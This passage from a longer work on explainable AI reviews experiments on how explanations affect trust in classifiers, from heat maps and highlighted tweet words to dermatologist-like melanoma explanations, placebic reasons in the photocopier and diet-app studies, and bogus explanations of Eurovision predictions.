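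Workers on Mechanical Turk compared explanations from both classifiers, and most correctly picked the second as the one that would do better in the real world. So people without training in machine learning can identify the worse classifier by the irrelevant reasons in its explanations, at least when they can compare it with a better one.

### Boxes around ears and boxes around trees

*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with the control group that the husky experiment lacked. Sixty students each looked at 40 pictures of cats and dogs, with labels that supposedly came from a classifier. In fact, the researchers had chosen the labels themselves, making 95 percent of them correct for some participants and 70 percent for others.

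The researchers also drew the explanations by hand, using transparent red boxes as a simple kind of heat map. One group saw boxes around eyes, ears, snouts and paws. Another saw boxes around trees in the background or nondescript patches of fur, and a third saw no boxes. Before the experiment, the researchers had 14 people rate the boxes, and they redrew or dropped any box that fewer than 80 percent of the raters put in the intended category.

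The study measured how accurate participants thought the system was, rather than trust itself. After the 40 pictures, participants saw 50 new ones without labels and predicted for each whether the system would get it right. The percentage they expected it to get right was an implicit estimate of its accuracy. Then they gave an explicit estimate between 0 and 100 percent. The researchers compared both estimates with the accuracy participants had observed.

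Participants who had seen the meaningless boxes underestimated the system's accuracy. Their implicit estimates were significantly lower than those of participants who had seen meaningful boxes or none. Nourani and colleagues show the average shortfall only in a graph, without giving it in percentage points. The type of explanation accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in participants' errors on the implicit estimates and 13 percent on the explicit ones. On the explicit estimates, the meaningless boxes made a significant difference only compared with no boxes.

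Meaningful boxes did not raise the estimates above those of the group without explanations. This fits the expectation that a bad reason lowers trust more than a good reason raises it. But each of the six combinations of accuracy and explanation had only about ten people, so the study could easily have missed a small increase.

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, followed this with a real system that answered questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate. They recruited 160 people on Mechanical Turk and asked each 20 questions, 16 of which the system answered correctly. Its explanations marked the relevant segments of the video and listed the actions and objects it had detected. One group saw these explanations, a second saw explanations that belonged to different questions, a third saw only the system's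 answers, and a fourth worked without the system.

Participants agreed with the system most often when they saw the correct explanations, less often when they saw none, and least often when they saw the mismatched ones. Those with mismatched explanations also made more errors than people who worked without the system. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how accurate they thought the system was, on either the implicit or the explicit measure. The video study therefore did not reproduce the main finding of 2019, although the mismatched explanations clearly reduced reliance. One possible reason is that participants in the video study saw the correct answer after every question, so they could track how often the system was right.

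The fall in agreement may not be entirely due to distrust, because a bad explanation in this experiment could mislead people about the claim as well as about the source. If the system answers that someone did cut an orange, but its explanation points to a part of the video where nobody touches one, the participant has some reason to answer "no", whatever she thinks of the system.

### Highlighted words in offensive tweets

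Unlike these two experiments, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) compared real classifiers of different quality, using tweets instead of pictures. Participants first judged for themselves whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judged the same tweets again with a classifier's labels beside them. The study collected 286 valid responses. One classifier was right for 97 percent of tweets and another for 76 percent. The third was right for only 3 percent because the researchers had trained it on reversed labels.

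High-fidelity explanations highlighted the four words in each tweet that had most influenced the classifier, and low-fidelity ones highlighted four words at random. As a check, the researchers gave the classifiers only the highlighted words. The classifiers returned the same label as for the full tweet at least 97 percent of the time with the high-fidelity words, compared with 72 to 77 percent with the random words.

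The table gives average trust scores from a questionnaire with 19 items, where higher numbers mean more trust.

| Accuracy of the classifier | No explanation | High-fidelity words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 percent | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76 percent | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 percent | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected the scores most. Even with random words, the best classifier scored slightly higher than the middle one did with any explanation. The middle classifier's scores are what one would expect if people can recognise a bad reason, but faithful words lowered the best classifier's score as much as random ones did.

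Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that the words in the faithful explanations also looked odd. A classifier relies on statistical associations, so the words that influence it may not be the ones a human reader would find offensive. The explanations would then be faithful but implausible, like the eyeball in the brain scan. This is a guess, since the study did not measure how relevant the words seemed to participants.

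When participants had judged a tweet correctly and the best classifier had labelled it wrongly, they switched to the wrong label 36 percent of the time if they had seen the faithful words, 17 percent if they had seen random words, and 6 percent if they had seen no explanation. The group that saw no explanation had reported the most trust, yet it was the least likely to adopt the classifier's mistakes. These percentages come from very few cases, because the best classifier made so few mistakes, and the researchers call the results ambiguous.

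Nourani and colleagues concluded from their picture experiment that users care more about understanding a system's logic than about its track record. The tweet experiment suggests the opposite. The picture experiment shows that explanations can distort people's estimates of a system's accuracy, but it can't show whether logic or track record matters more to them, because it measured only how far those estimates were from the actual accuracy.

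### When the distrust was deserved

The students who stopped trusting the wolf classifier were right. It had labelled eight of ten photographs correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow and most of the huskies did not, so it would have failed on wolves in summer.

The participants who saw boxes around trees had no such flaw to discover. The system's accuracy was fixed, and everyone could see whether a picture showed a cat or a dog. Yet they estimated a success rate lower than the one they had seen over 40 pictures.

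Judging by the figures in the previous section's worked example, a participant who concluded from the boxes that the system had been guessing would have given them far too much weight. In that example, a reliable source was right 90 percent of the time and a guessing one 50 percent. The reliable source is then about 200 million times as likely as the guessing one to get 38 out of 40 answers right. The guessing source was seven times as likely to cite the wristwatch, but that hardly matters beside such a record.

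But a system can have a good record without guessing and still fail on new pictures. If it recognised dogs by the grass around them, it might be right about 95 percent of photographs taken in parks and wrong about most dogs on sofas. Its record would show this only if it included dogs on sofas. The implicit estimate concerned new pictures, so anyone who took the boxes at face value had reason to be somewhat pessimistic. The explicit estimate was arguably more about past performance, and the boxes seem to have affected it less, although the researchers did not test that difference.

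In the tweet experiment, the random words contained no information about the classifier. The middle classifier was the same program with the same labels in all three conditions, and only the method for choosing the highlighted words changed. Participants who rated the classifier lower after seeing random words were blaming it for a fault in the explanation.

### A bad classifier or a bad map

Someone who sees a heat map highlighting a wristwatch likewise can't tell whether the classifier or the map is at fault. Nourani and colleagues make the same point about their own boxes, noting that a patch of grass that means little to a person might be what determined a real classifier's label.

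Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested how well heat maps distinguish the two possibilities. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs in photographs, using three versions of the training data. In the first, a translucent watermark was on 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it was on half of each, so it did not help tell them apart. The third had no watermarks.

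The first kind of classifier came to rely on the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The second kind scored 0.89 in both cases. A good heat map should therefore have marked the watermark much more strongly for the first kind than for the second.

None of the five methods that Clark and colleagues tried did this. The watermark stood out in the maps for every kind of classifier, including the one trained on pictures without watermarks. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45 percent of the variation in how strongly the maps marked that area, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3 percent. A simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no classifier, produced similar maps.

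In the Bayesian model, a heat map highlighting the watermark had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the hypothesis that the classifier relied on the watermark. This matters for a well-known 2019 demonstration, in which researchers concluded from a heat map that a horse classifier depended on a photographer's watermark. They may have been right about the classifier, but the map would probably have marked the watermark even if they were wrong. LIME was not among the five methods and works differently, by removing parts of the picture, so the result may not apply to the snow.

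Clark and colleagues also describe a case in which a classifier uses an irrelevant feature to improve its judgement. A watermark across an animal's face changes the pixels there, and a classifier can use the watermark to correct for this, even if it is equally common on cats and dogs. Similarly, a doctor who notices a yellow lamp in the room allows for it when she judges the colour of a mole. The lamp by itself is no evidence about the mole, and an explanation that cited it might sound absurd, but noticing it helps her judge the colour more accurately.

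A more direct check is to change the feature and see whether the verdict changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used this check in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* to decide which of their classifiers were defective. Some of these estimated a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, and the researchers had added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child before puberty. They then added the tag to images that a classifier had placed in other categories. They counted the classifier as defective if more than 85 percent of these images moved to "pre-puberty", and as sound if fewer than 10 percent moved, whichever of their artificial features they added.

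Heat maps were less clear. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match and two random images score close to 0. Maps of the defective classifier scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, but maps of the sound one scored between 0.46 and 0.61. The maps gave some indication of which classifier used the tag, but a doctor who saw only one map could easily suspect the wrong classifier.

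### Flaws that nobody has warned the user about

The questions in the husky experiment prompted students to think about how the classifier worked, but a user outside the laboratory may have no reason to suspect a problem. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether this matters. Their 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, judged dog-breed classifiers, some sound and some dependent on a spurious feature. The researchers warned only some participants that such features might be present.

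Each participant saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three kinds of explanation. The first was a heat map. The second was a set of concept scores, which show how much a prediction depends on named features such as a tag. The third was the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The table gives participants' median rating of how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

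| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Defective classifier, no warning | Defective classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the defective classifier. Only participants who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2. That conclusion is fair if the aim is to keep defective classifiers out of use, but the heat maps did have an effect. Without a warning, people who saw them gave the sound classifier a 4 and the defective one a 3, while people who saw no explanation gave both a 4. Seeing the irrelevant feature seems to have made participants hesitate without persuading them that the classifier was unfit. Clinicians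 have also followed a biased pneumonia model despite its heat maps.

Two later user studies addressed different questions. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants marked the irrelevant features that a classifier used, but the instructions had already described a classifier that confused wolves with snow. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience used heat maps to rate their trust in classifications. The researchers varied how they trained the classifiers and did not set out to compare relevant features with irrelevant ones.

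Even an attentive user may miss the problem, because a heat map can't mark something that is missing from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier of sheep and cows that had come to depend on a red patch in its training pictures. It labelled a sheep without the patch as a cow, and an ordinary heat map of that picture could not show why. The patch showed up only when the researchers looked for the training pictures that had most influenced the mistake. Similarly, Ribeiro's classifier took a wolf for a husky because the picture had no snow, and a heat map could not mark the missing snow.

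Other flaws appear too rarely for a user to come across them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) proposes combining the heat maps of many pictures into a table that shows how much each kind of region, such as sky or grass, influenced the classifier. In tests on two sets of images, these tables revealed spurious features even when only a small fraction of the pictures contained them. Because a table requires many heat maps, a patient who receives one verdict with one heat map cannot make one.

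## Dermatologists who recognise the cited features: the melanoma study

Almost anyone can see that snow is a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf, but far fewer people, dermatologists among them, can judge whether grey patterns in a mole are a good reason for calling it malignant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether dermatologists would trust a melanoma classifier more if it cited the features that they look for themselves. Most developers of skin-cancer classifiers do not restrict them to such features, and some classifiers rely on things that no dermatologist would mention.

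### What skin-cancer classifiers use

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined how five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, tell melanomas from harmless look-alikes. For each classifier, they trained an image generator to make two versions of a photograph, altered just enough that the classifier judged one benign and the other malignant. Two dermatologists independently noted the differences within thousands of these pairs, without knowing which version was which. The training discouraged changes that didn't affect the verdict, so a difference that kept appearing was probably a feature the classifier used.

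Some of the photographs were ordinary, and others were dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The table lists some of the features the dermatologists noted.

| Feature | Medical relevance | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the lesion | Suggests melanoma | Towards "malignant", with one exception |
| More colours in the lesion | Suggests melanoma | Usually towards "malignant" |
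| Irregular network of pigment | Suggests melanoma | Influenced three of the five on dermoscopic images |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | May reflect age or sun exposure, but no diagnostic guideline includes them | Differed between classifiers |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | May show where on the body the lesion is | Usually towards "benign" on dermoscopic images |
| Pink tint over the whole picture | None, since it depends on lighting or the camera | Differed between classifiers |

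DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of colour directly by altering it in 20,260 images. A pinker tint made one of the academic classifiers more likely to return "benign" and one of the apps more likely to return "malignant". An explanation that cited the tint would justify distrust as much as one that cited a wristwatch.

The exception in the first row is a classifier called ModelDerm. It was not trained on dermoscopic images, and on those images darker pigment made it more likely to classify a lesion as benign. If an explanation cited only the lesion's pigment, a dermatologist would probably approve, even though the pigment should have counted the other way. To judge a reason, she needs to know both which feature the classifier used and which way it counted.

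Sensible features don't guarantee a correct verdict either. One of the apps, Scanoma, labelled a harmless lesion malignant partly because of its dark pigment and irregular network, and the dermatologists on the research team would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. Of all the classifiers, Scanoma most often agreed with the two dermatologists about which version of a picture looked more malignant, but others were more accurate.

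### A system that cites dermatologists' own criteria

DeGrave and colleagues suspect that heat maps would miss most of the features in the table. A heat map marks a place, and a lesion's pigment, colours and network all occupy the same place. Chanda and colleagues argue that a dermatologist who sees a glow over the lower left of a lesion will look there for a relevant feature and, if she finds one, assume that the system used it. The system may instead have used a ruler or a pen mark in the same area.

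Chanda and colleagues therefore built a system that names the feature and shows where it is. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on explainable systems for skin cancer, only eight of which used written explanations in concepts that dermatologists know.

The researchers listed established criteria for distinguishing melanomas from harmless moles. Signs of melanoma include grey patterns, white lines, and black dots near the lesion's edge. Signs of a harmless mole include having only one pattern and one colour. Fourteen dermatologists then reviewed 3,611 dermoscopic images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. They knew each diagnosis, and they chose the criteria that supported it and marked where these appeared in the image.

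The system learned to detect the criteria, and it returns "melanoma" if it finds at least two signs of melanoma. The criteria cited in its explanation therefore determine its diagnosis, so the explanation is faithful in an important respect. But how the system recognises a grey pattern is as obscure as in any other image classifier. The design also excludes any feature that predicts melanoma well but is unknown to dermatologists.

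During training, the researchers penalised the system when its heat maps did not match the areas dermatologists had marked. Afterwards, the maps were on average 36 times as strong inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4 times for an ordinary classifier. Chanda and colleagues take this as evidence that their system relies less on irrelevant surroundings. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because the system was trained to produce such maps.

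The system's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) was 81 percent, compared with 80 percent for the ordinary classifier, so using familiar criteria apparently did not make it less accurate.

### What the explanations changed

The study ran from July to December 2022 and had three phases, with at least two weeks between them. In the first, clinicians diagnosed the lesions in 15 images without help, chose the criteria behind each diagnosis from the list, and marked them on the image. In the second, they diagnosed the same lesions while seeing the system's diagnosis of each one. In the third, they also saw its explanation, which named the criteria, outlined the relevant areas, and indicated how strong the evidence was. Nobody told them that the lesions were the same each time. Of the 116 people who finished, 82 were board-certified dermatologists,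 33 were residents and one was a specialist nurse.

The clinicians' balanced accuracy was 66.2 percent without help. The table compares the two phases in which they had help. The averages for confidence and trust combine the separate figures that Chanda and colleagues give for verdicts with strong and weak evidence.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
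| Confidence in their own diagnosis (1 to 10) | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the system's decision (1 to 10) | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Agreement with the system | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised trust by 17.5 percent and confidence by 12.3 percent. The changes in the table are much smaller, probably because the researchers averaged the percentage changes for individual images. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the average rating stays the same, but the percentage changes of +100 and −50 average +25. The rise in trust is statistically clear but modest, about a quarter of a point out of ten.

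Adding explanations to the verdict did not clearly raise accuracy. Results were better for 52 clinicians, worse for 34 and unchanged for 30, and the average gain of 0.9 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The verdict alone had already raised accuracy by 6 points.

Some of the rise in trust may have come from familiarity rather than from the cited features. All the clinicians went through the phases in the same order, so by the time they saw explanations they had already worked with the system once and looked at each lesion twice. A comparison group that again got verdicts without explanations in the third phase would have shown how much trust grows through familiarity.

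### Whether the extra trust was well placed

Trusting this system more was not necessarily a mistake, even though the clinicians did not become more accurate. The system was right more often than they were, even when they had its help. A clinician who copied all of its diagnoses would have scored around 81 percent.

Ideally, an explanation would help clinicians see which verdicts to follow. Chanda and colleagues compared trust between phases, not between right and wrong verdicts, but their figures on agreement give some indication of whether explanations did this. If the system was wrong about 19 percent of the images, agreement with its correct verdicts rose from about 80 to 82 percent. Agreement with its wrong verdicts rose by 4.8 percentage points, but this may be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 11. There is no sign that explanations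 made clinicians more selective.

Relevant reasons might fail to help because a harmless mole that the system mistakes for a melanoma often does have features of a melanoma, like the lesion that Scanoma misclassified. A dermatologist who checks for the cited features will find them and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

### Trust and shared reasons

The clinicians had recorded their own reasons in the first phase, so Chanda and colleagues could compare these with the system's. They measured the overlap as twice the number of shared criteria, divided by the sum of the number on the clinician's list and the number on the system's. If a clinician lists grey patterns and black dots, and the system lists grey patterns and white lines, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2), or 0.5.

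The average overlap between clinicians and the system was 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two clinicians who had seen the same lesion. The researchers call this strong alignment, but it is strong only compared with the dermatologists' agreement with one another, which was low. The median was close to zero in both comparisons, so two explanations of the same lesion often had nothing in common.

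Whether the system agreed with the clinician's own diagnosis influenced trust much more than overlap did. Clinicians rated their trust in the system's decision at 7.55 on average when it matched their diagnosis and 4.80 when it did not. Like some of Tešić and Hahn's participants, they thought well of a source that told them what they already believed. To see whether overlap went with trust, Chanda and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where clinician and system agreed.

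In those cases the correlation between overlap and trust was 0.087, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When the clinician and the system had both diagnosed melanoma, the correlation was 0.23, so clinicians trusted the system somewhat more when its reasons overlapped more with their own. When both had diagnosed a harmless mole, it was −0.1, so more overlap went with very slightly less trust.

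Chanda and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. The reason the system gave most often for harmless moles was "melanoma simulator", because one annotator had chosen it for most of the harmless moles in the training data. Many clinicians did not accept this reason. It is also close to a placebic explanation, since calling a mole a melanoma look-alike more or less repeats that it is not a melanoma.

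Even the correlation for melanomas would not show that shared reasons cause trust, because the researchers did not vary the overlap between the clinician's reasons and the system's. The overlap depended on the lesion and the clinician, and both could affect trust in other ways. For example, the clinician and the system will both name the conspicuous features of a textbook melanoma, and the clinician will also feel sure that the system's verdict is right. Overlap and trust would then be correlated even if she ignored the explanation.

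The researchers tested this possibility with the trust ratings from the second phase, before the clinicians had seen any explanations. If obvious cases were responsible, those ratings should also have been higher where the overlap was higher. The correlation was −0.05, which is evidence that the explanations mattered. But this check pooled both diagnoses, so a positive correlation for melanomas and a negative one for harmless moles could have cancelled out.

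The check also cannot rule out differences between clinicians that matter only when they have an explanation to read. A clinician who knows the list's terminology well will tend to choose the same criteria as the system. She may also appreciate any explanation that uses that terminology, even one that differs from her own.

Overlap is an imperfect measure of relevance. Clinicians recorded their reasons at least a month before they saw the system's. If the system then pointed out black dots that a clinician had missed, the overlap would be low, but she might be impressed. Dermatologists accept all the signs of melanoma on the list, so for melanomas the study compared relevant reasons a clinician had given with relevant reasons she had not. It included no irrelevant reason comparable to the wristwatch. To test one, the researchers would have had to randomly vary whether the explanation cited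 the clinician's own criteria, other accepted criteria, or something like the texture of the surrounding skin.

### The eye-tracking follow-up

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with an improved system and 76 dermatologists, and recorded where they looked. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images with the system's verdicts alone and then, at least two weeks later, the same images with explanations added. This time their accuracy rose, from 79.9 to 82.7 percent. The new system was more accurate than the old one and showed only its highest-confidence explanation, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence. The researchers suggest any of these changes could account for the better result.

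The benefit is again uncertain, because the explanations always came second. The gain was not statistically significant in the smaller part of the study, where 25 dermatologists wore a dedicated eye-tracking device. Nobody rated trust, so the follow-up can't show whether trust and accuracy rose together.

The eye movements show that the dermatologists did not simply accept what they saw. With explanations, their eyes rested on an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed with the system and 16.7 when they agreed. But the difference was almost as large without explanations, so disagreement seems to have prompted them to look more closely whether or not the system gave a reason.

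### Recipients who cannot judge the reasons

If explanations work by citing features that the recipient knows to matter, they should do more for people who know more. The 2024 study gives some support for this, since clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more accuracy from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely used it did best with bare verdicts, and their accuracy fell most when explanations were added. The follow-up found no such relation, but it measured experience in years as a dermatologist, which may not involve much dermoscopy.

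A larger difference in knowledge has clearer effects. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, compared 56 novices, mostly computing students, with 55 people who had studied entomology at university for at least a year. Both groups saw 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, with labels that supposedly came from a classifier. Of these labels, 19 were correct. Half of each group saw the correct labels first, and half saw the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures.

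The novices trusted the system whatever order they saw the labels in, and greatly overestimated its accuracy. The order made a large difference to the people who knew about insects. Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lost it as the errors appeared. When the errors came first, participants began with low trust, and for most of them it stayed low after the labels became correct. One noticed the improvement but found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive.

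Nourani and colleagues conclude that early errors do lasting damage to experts' trust. Part of their evidence is that experts who saw the errors first gave lower average ratings over the eight occasions. But their average would be lower even without lasting damage. A participant who just reported the share of correct labels so far would have averaged about 80 percent if the correct labels came first and 17 percent if they came last.

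The final accuracy estimates are better evidence, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 labels. Experts who had seen the errors first still gave lower estimates than those who had seen them last. In the Bayesian model, the order of the evidence does not affect the final belief. Experts who thought the system had changed should have given more weight to its recent performance, which would have led to higher estimates in the group that saw the errors first than in the group that saw them last.

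The explanations in this experiment were heat maps that an entomologist had drawn over the parts of each animal she would use to identify it. The maps therefore always marked relevant features, even when the label was wrong. Because the researchers did not vary this, the experiment can't show how experts and novices react to irrelevant reasons. But it does show how little a relevant reason helps someone who can't check it. A novice can see that the map marks a butterfly's wing and not the leaf behind it, and may know that wings are useful for identifying butterflies, but still can't tell whether this wing belongs to the species on the label.

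A patient who reads that his mole has grey patterns is in much the same position. He would recognise that a wristwatch is a bad reason for a diagnosis, but he would probably accept any feature with a medical name. Dermatologists can judge whether such a feature is relevant, although clinicians have sometimes followed a system whose explanation they knew enough to reject.

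## When irrelevant reasons do not lower trust: photocopier requests and a biased pneumonia model

A bad reason can lower trust only if the recipient notices that it is bad. Most of the students in the husky experiment noticed the snow, and fewer trusted the classifier afterwards. In other studies, people went along with a request or a diagnosis even though the reason given was empty or plainly irrelevant. The most famous of these studies took place beside a photocopier and did not involve a computer system.

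### Asking to use the photocopier

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested whether people attend to the content of a reason or respond only to its form. An experimenter approached people using the copier in a library at the City University of New York and, just before they paid, asked to go first to copy either 5 or 20 pages. Some of the 120 people heard only this request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or a placebic one, "because I have to make copies".

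Nobody asks to use a photocopier without having copies to make, so the placebic reason adds nothing. Someone who considers its content should respond as if she had heard no reason. Langer and colleagues expected people to consider the content only when the favour was large, that is, when the experimenter had more pages to copy than the person at the machine. When the experimenter had fewer, they expected people to follow a habit of agreeing to any small request that comes with a reason.

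The table shows how many people let the experimenter go first.

| | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

For small favours, the placebic reason worked as well as the real one. For large favours, the placebic reason worked no better than giving no reason. The real reason seemed to help, but its effect was not statistically significant.

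Later writers often cite only the top row. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) discusses a business book that claims the placebic reason persuaded people as well as the real one. With both rows combined, 37.5 percent of people agreed when given no reason, 50 percent when given the placebic reason and 62.5 percent when given the real one. The placebic reason raised agreement half as much as the real one, and its advantage of 12.5 points over no reason has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be chance.

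For small favours alone, the advantage is 33 points with a standard error of 14. Gelman is sceptical of this too, because a small study allows many comparisons, and any that reaches statistical significance will look large. That objection is weaker if the researchers chose the comparison in advance, as Langer and colleagues say they did. For large favours, by the same method, the data are compatible with anything from a 24-point fall to a 24-point rise, so we can't be confident that the placebic reason stopped working when the favour was large.

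Gelman looked for replications and found a partial one, Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), which did not reproduce the result. In her first study, with 82 people, experimenters at a copier were less successful when they said "because I don't want to wait" than when they said "because I feel really sick". In two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, reasons like not wanting to wait were also less successful than the requests Langer and colleagues had used. Folkes concluded that people do think about such requests. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one in the business book.

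Folkes's poor reason is more like the wristwatch than the placebic reason is. "I don't want to wait" has content that the listener can recognise as a bad reason for jumping a queue, whereas "I have to make copies" is true and gives the listener nothing to object to. In the Bayesian model, a reason that reliable and unreliable sources give equally often leaves belief unchanged, so a placebic explanation should not lower trust. If the small-favour result is real, the placebic reason's benefit needs an explanation.

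Langer and colleagues attribute the result to habit. Alternatively, a stranger who offers any reason may sound more considerate than one who merely asks, and this may be enough when the request is for only a few pages. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that the people at the copier may have been thinking, but not about what the researchers assumed.

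They also sent 40 secretaries a memo that said only to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Twenty-seven sent it back, including nine of the ten whose memo was an unsigned request, the most common form among memos the researchers had collected from wastepaper baskets. This looks like habit, but returning a sheet of paper takes little effort, and a secretary could reasonably assume that the sender had a purpose she didn't know about.

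The photocopier experiment also measured whether people would let someone use a copier, which is closer to reliance than to belief, and it gave them no claim that they might doubt. Researchers had to give placebic explanations to users of a system to find out whether such explanations affect trust in it.

### Placebic explanations in a diet app

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, asked 30 people to plan meals with a mobile app. The participants imagined they were planning for their mother, a nurse who wanted to lose a few kilograms and liked salad least of all foods. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. The app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so all participants received the same recommendations.

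Ten participants saw no explanations. Another ten saw placebic ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The remaining ten saw real explanations of how the app used her age, weight and height to work out figures such as her minimum calorie intake. These explanations also included the system's certainty about each recommendation.

The table shows how many of the ten people in each group agreed or strongly agreed with some of the statements in the questionnaire, and how many chose the salad.

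| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| The algorithm provides truthful information | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| I feel I have understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The placebic explanations seem to have raised trust nearly as much as the real ones. More people even felt that they had understood the algorithm after reading the placebic explanations, although these didn't explain it. With real explanations, however, six people strongly agreed with the first statement, compared with three with placebic ones. Eiband and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions because the groups were so small. The gap between 2 and 9 is still unlikely to be chance, but groups of ten can't establish that placebic and real explanations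 are equally good.

Another problem is that the placebic explanations weren't entirely empty. In one, participants read that they would reach the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is placebic, but it comes with a promise that the salad will work better than the alternatives, and the group without explanations apparently never read that promise. Some participants clearly responded to it. Three people in the placebic group who rejected the salad said they knew the algorithm promised a better result but did not want to disregard their mother's tastes. The four who chose it said they wanted the best possible result for her and so gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than her preferences.

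A better test would give every group the same promise and vary only the reason for it. This experiment suggests that people accept an app's unsupported assurance when little is at stake, which is less surprising than trusting the app because of an empty reason. All the participants also had a background in IT, so they may have expected the app to calculate sensibly regardless of its explanations.

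Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a paper on how well different explanations help people understand a system, cites one study in which placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier and another in which they raised trust only if people thought the explanation came from a human. An earlier study by the *Beyond Satisfaction* team compared placebic explanations of chess puzzles with actionable ones, which focus on what the user can change. Users given the actionable explanations did significantly better on tests, so placebic explanations are at least a poor way to teach. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on energy forecasts, attributes a rise in confidence to the mere presence of explanatory text, but its judges were language models standing in for human readers.

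### Bogus explanations of Eurovision predictions

A placebic explanation cites no feature. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that cited features the system had not used. They call these "bogus explanations", meaning plausible explanations with no faithfulness.

Participants listened to short clips of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, read the lyrics, and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They then saw predictions that supposedly came from an AI system called ABBA-cadabra, and could change their answers. The researchers had generated the predictions so that exactly half were correct and about half contradicted the participant's guess.

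Half of the 80 participants also saw an explanation with each prediction. The researchers produced each explanation by picking a section of the lyrics at random and asking ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if those words had influenced it most. One explanation cited a line about having thought it was already too late as a sign of "determination and perseverance" that would appeal to many viewers.

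When the AI contradicted them, participants switched to its answer only 8 percent of the time on average, with or without explanations. Ten of the 40 people without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven of the 40 who had them. On a trust questionnaire with scores from −2 to 2, the median was −0.55 without explanations and −0.22 with them. Only 31 people completed the questionnaire, and none of the differences in trust or switching was statistically significant. With so little switching in either group, the study had almost no chance of detecting a loss of reliance.

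The comments are more informative. Twenty-three participants commented on how plausible the explanations were, and only two called them implausible. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the song's tempo, although the researchers had told participants that the AI knew only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. No participant pointed out this contradiction. Several thought that the AI had too little information to predict well, but they could have concluded that from the description of the system alone.

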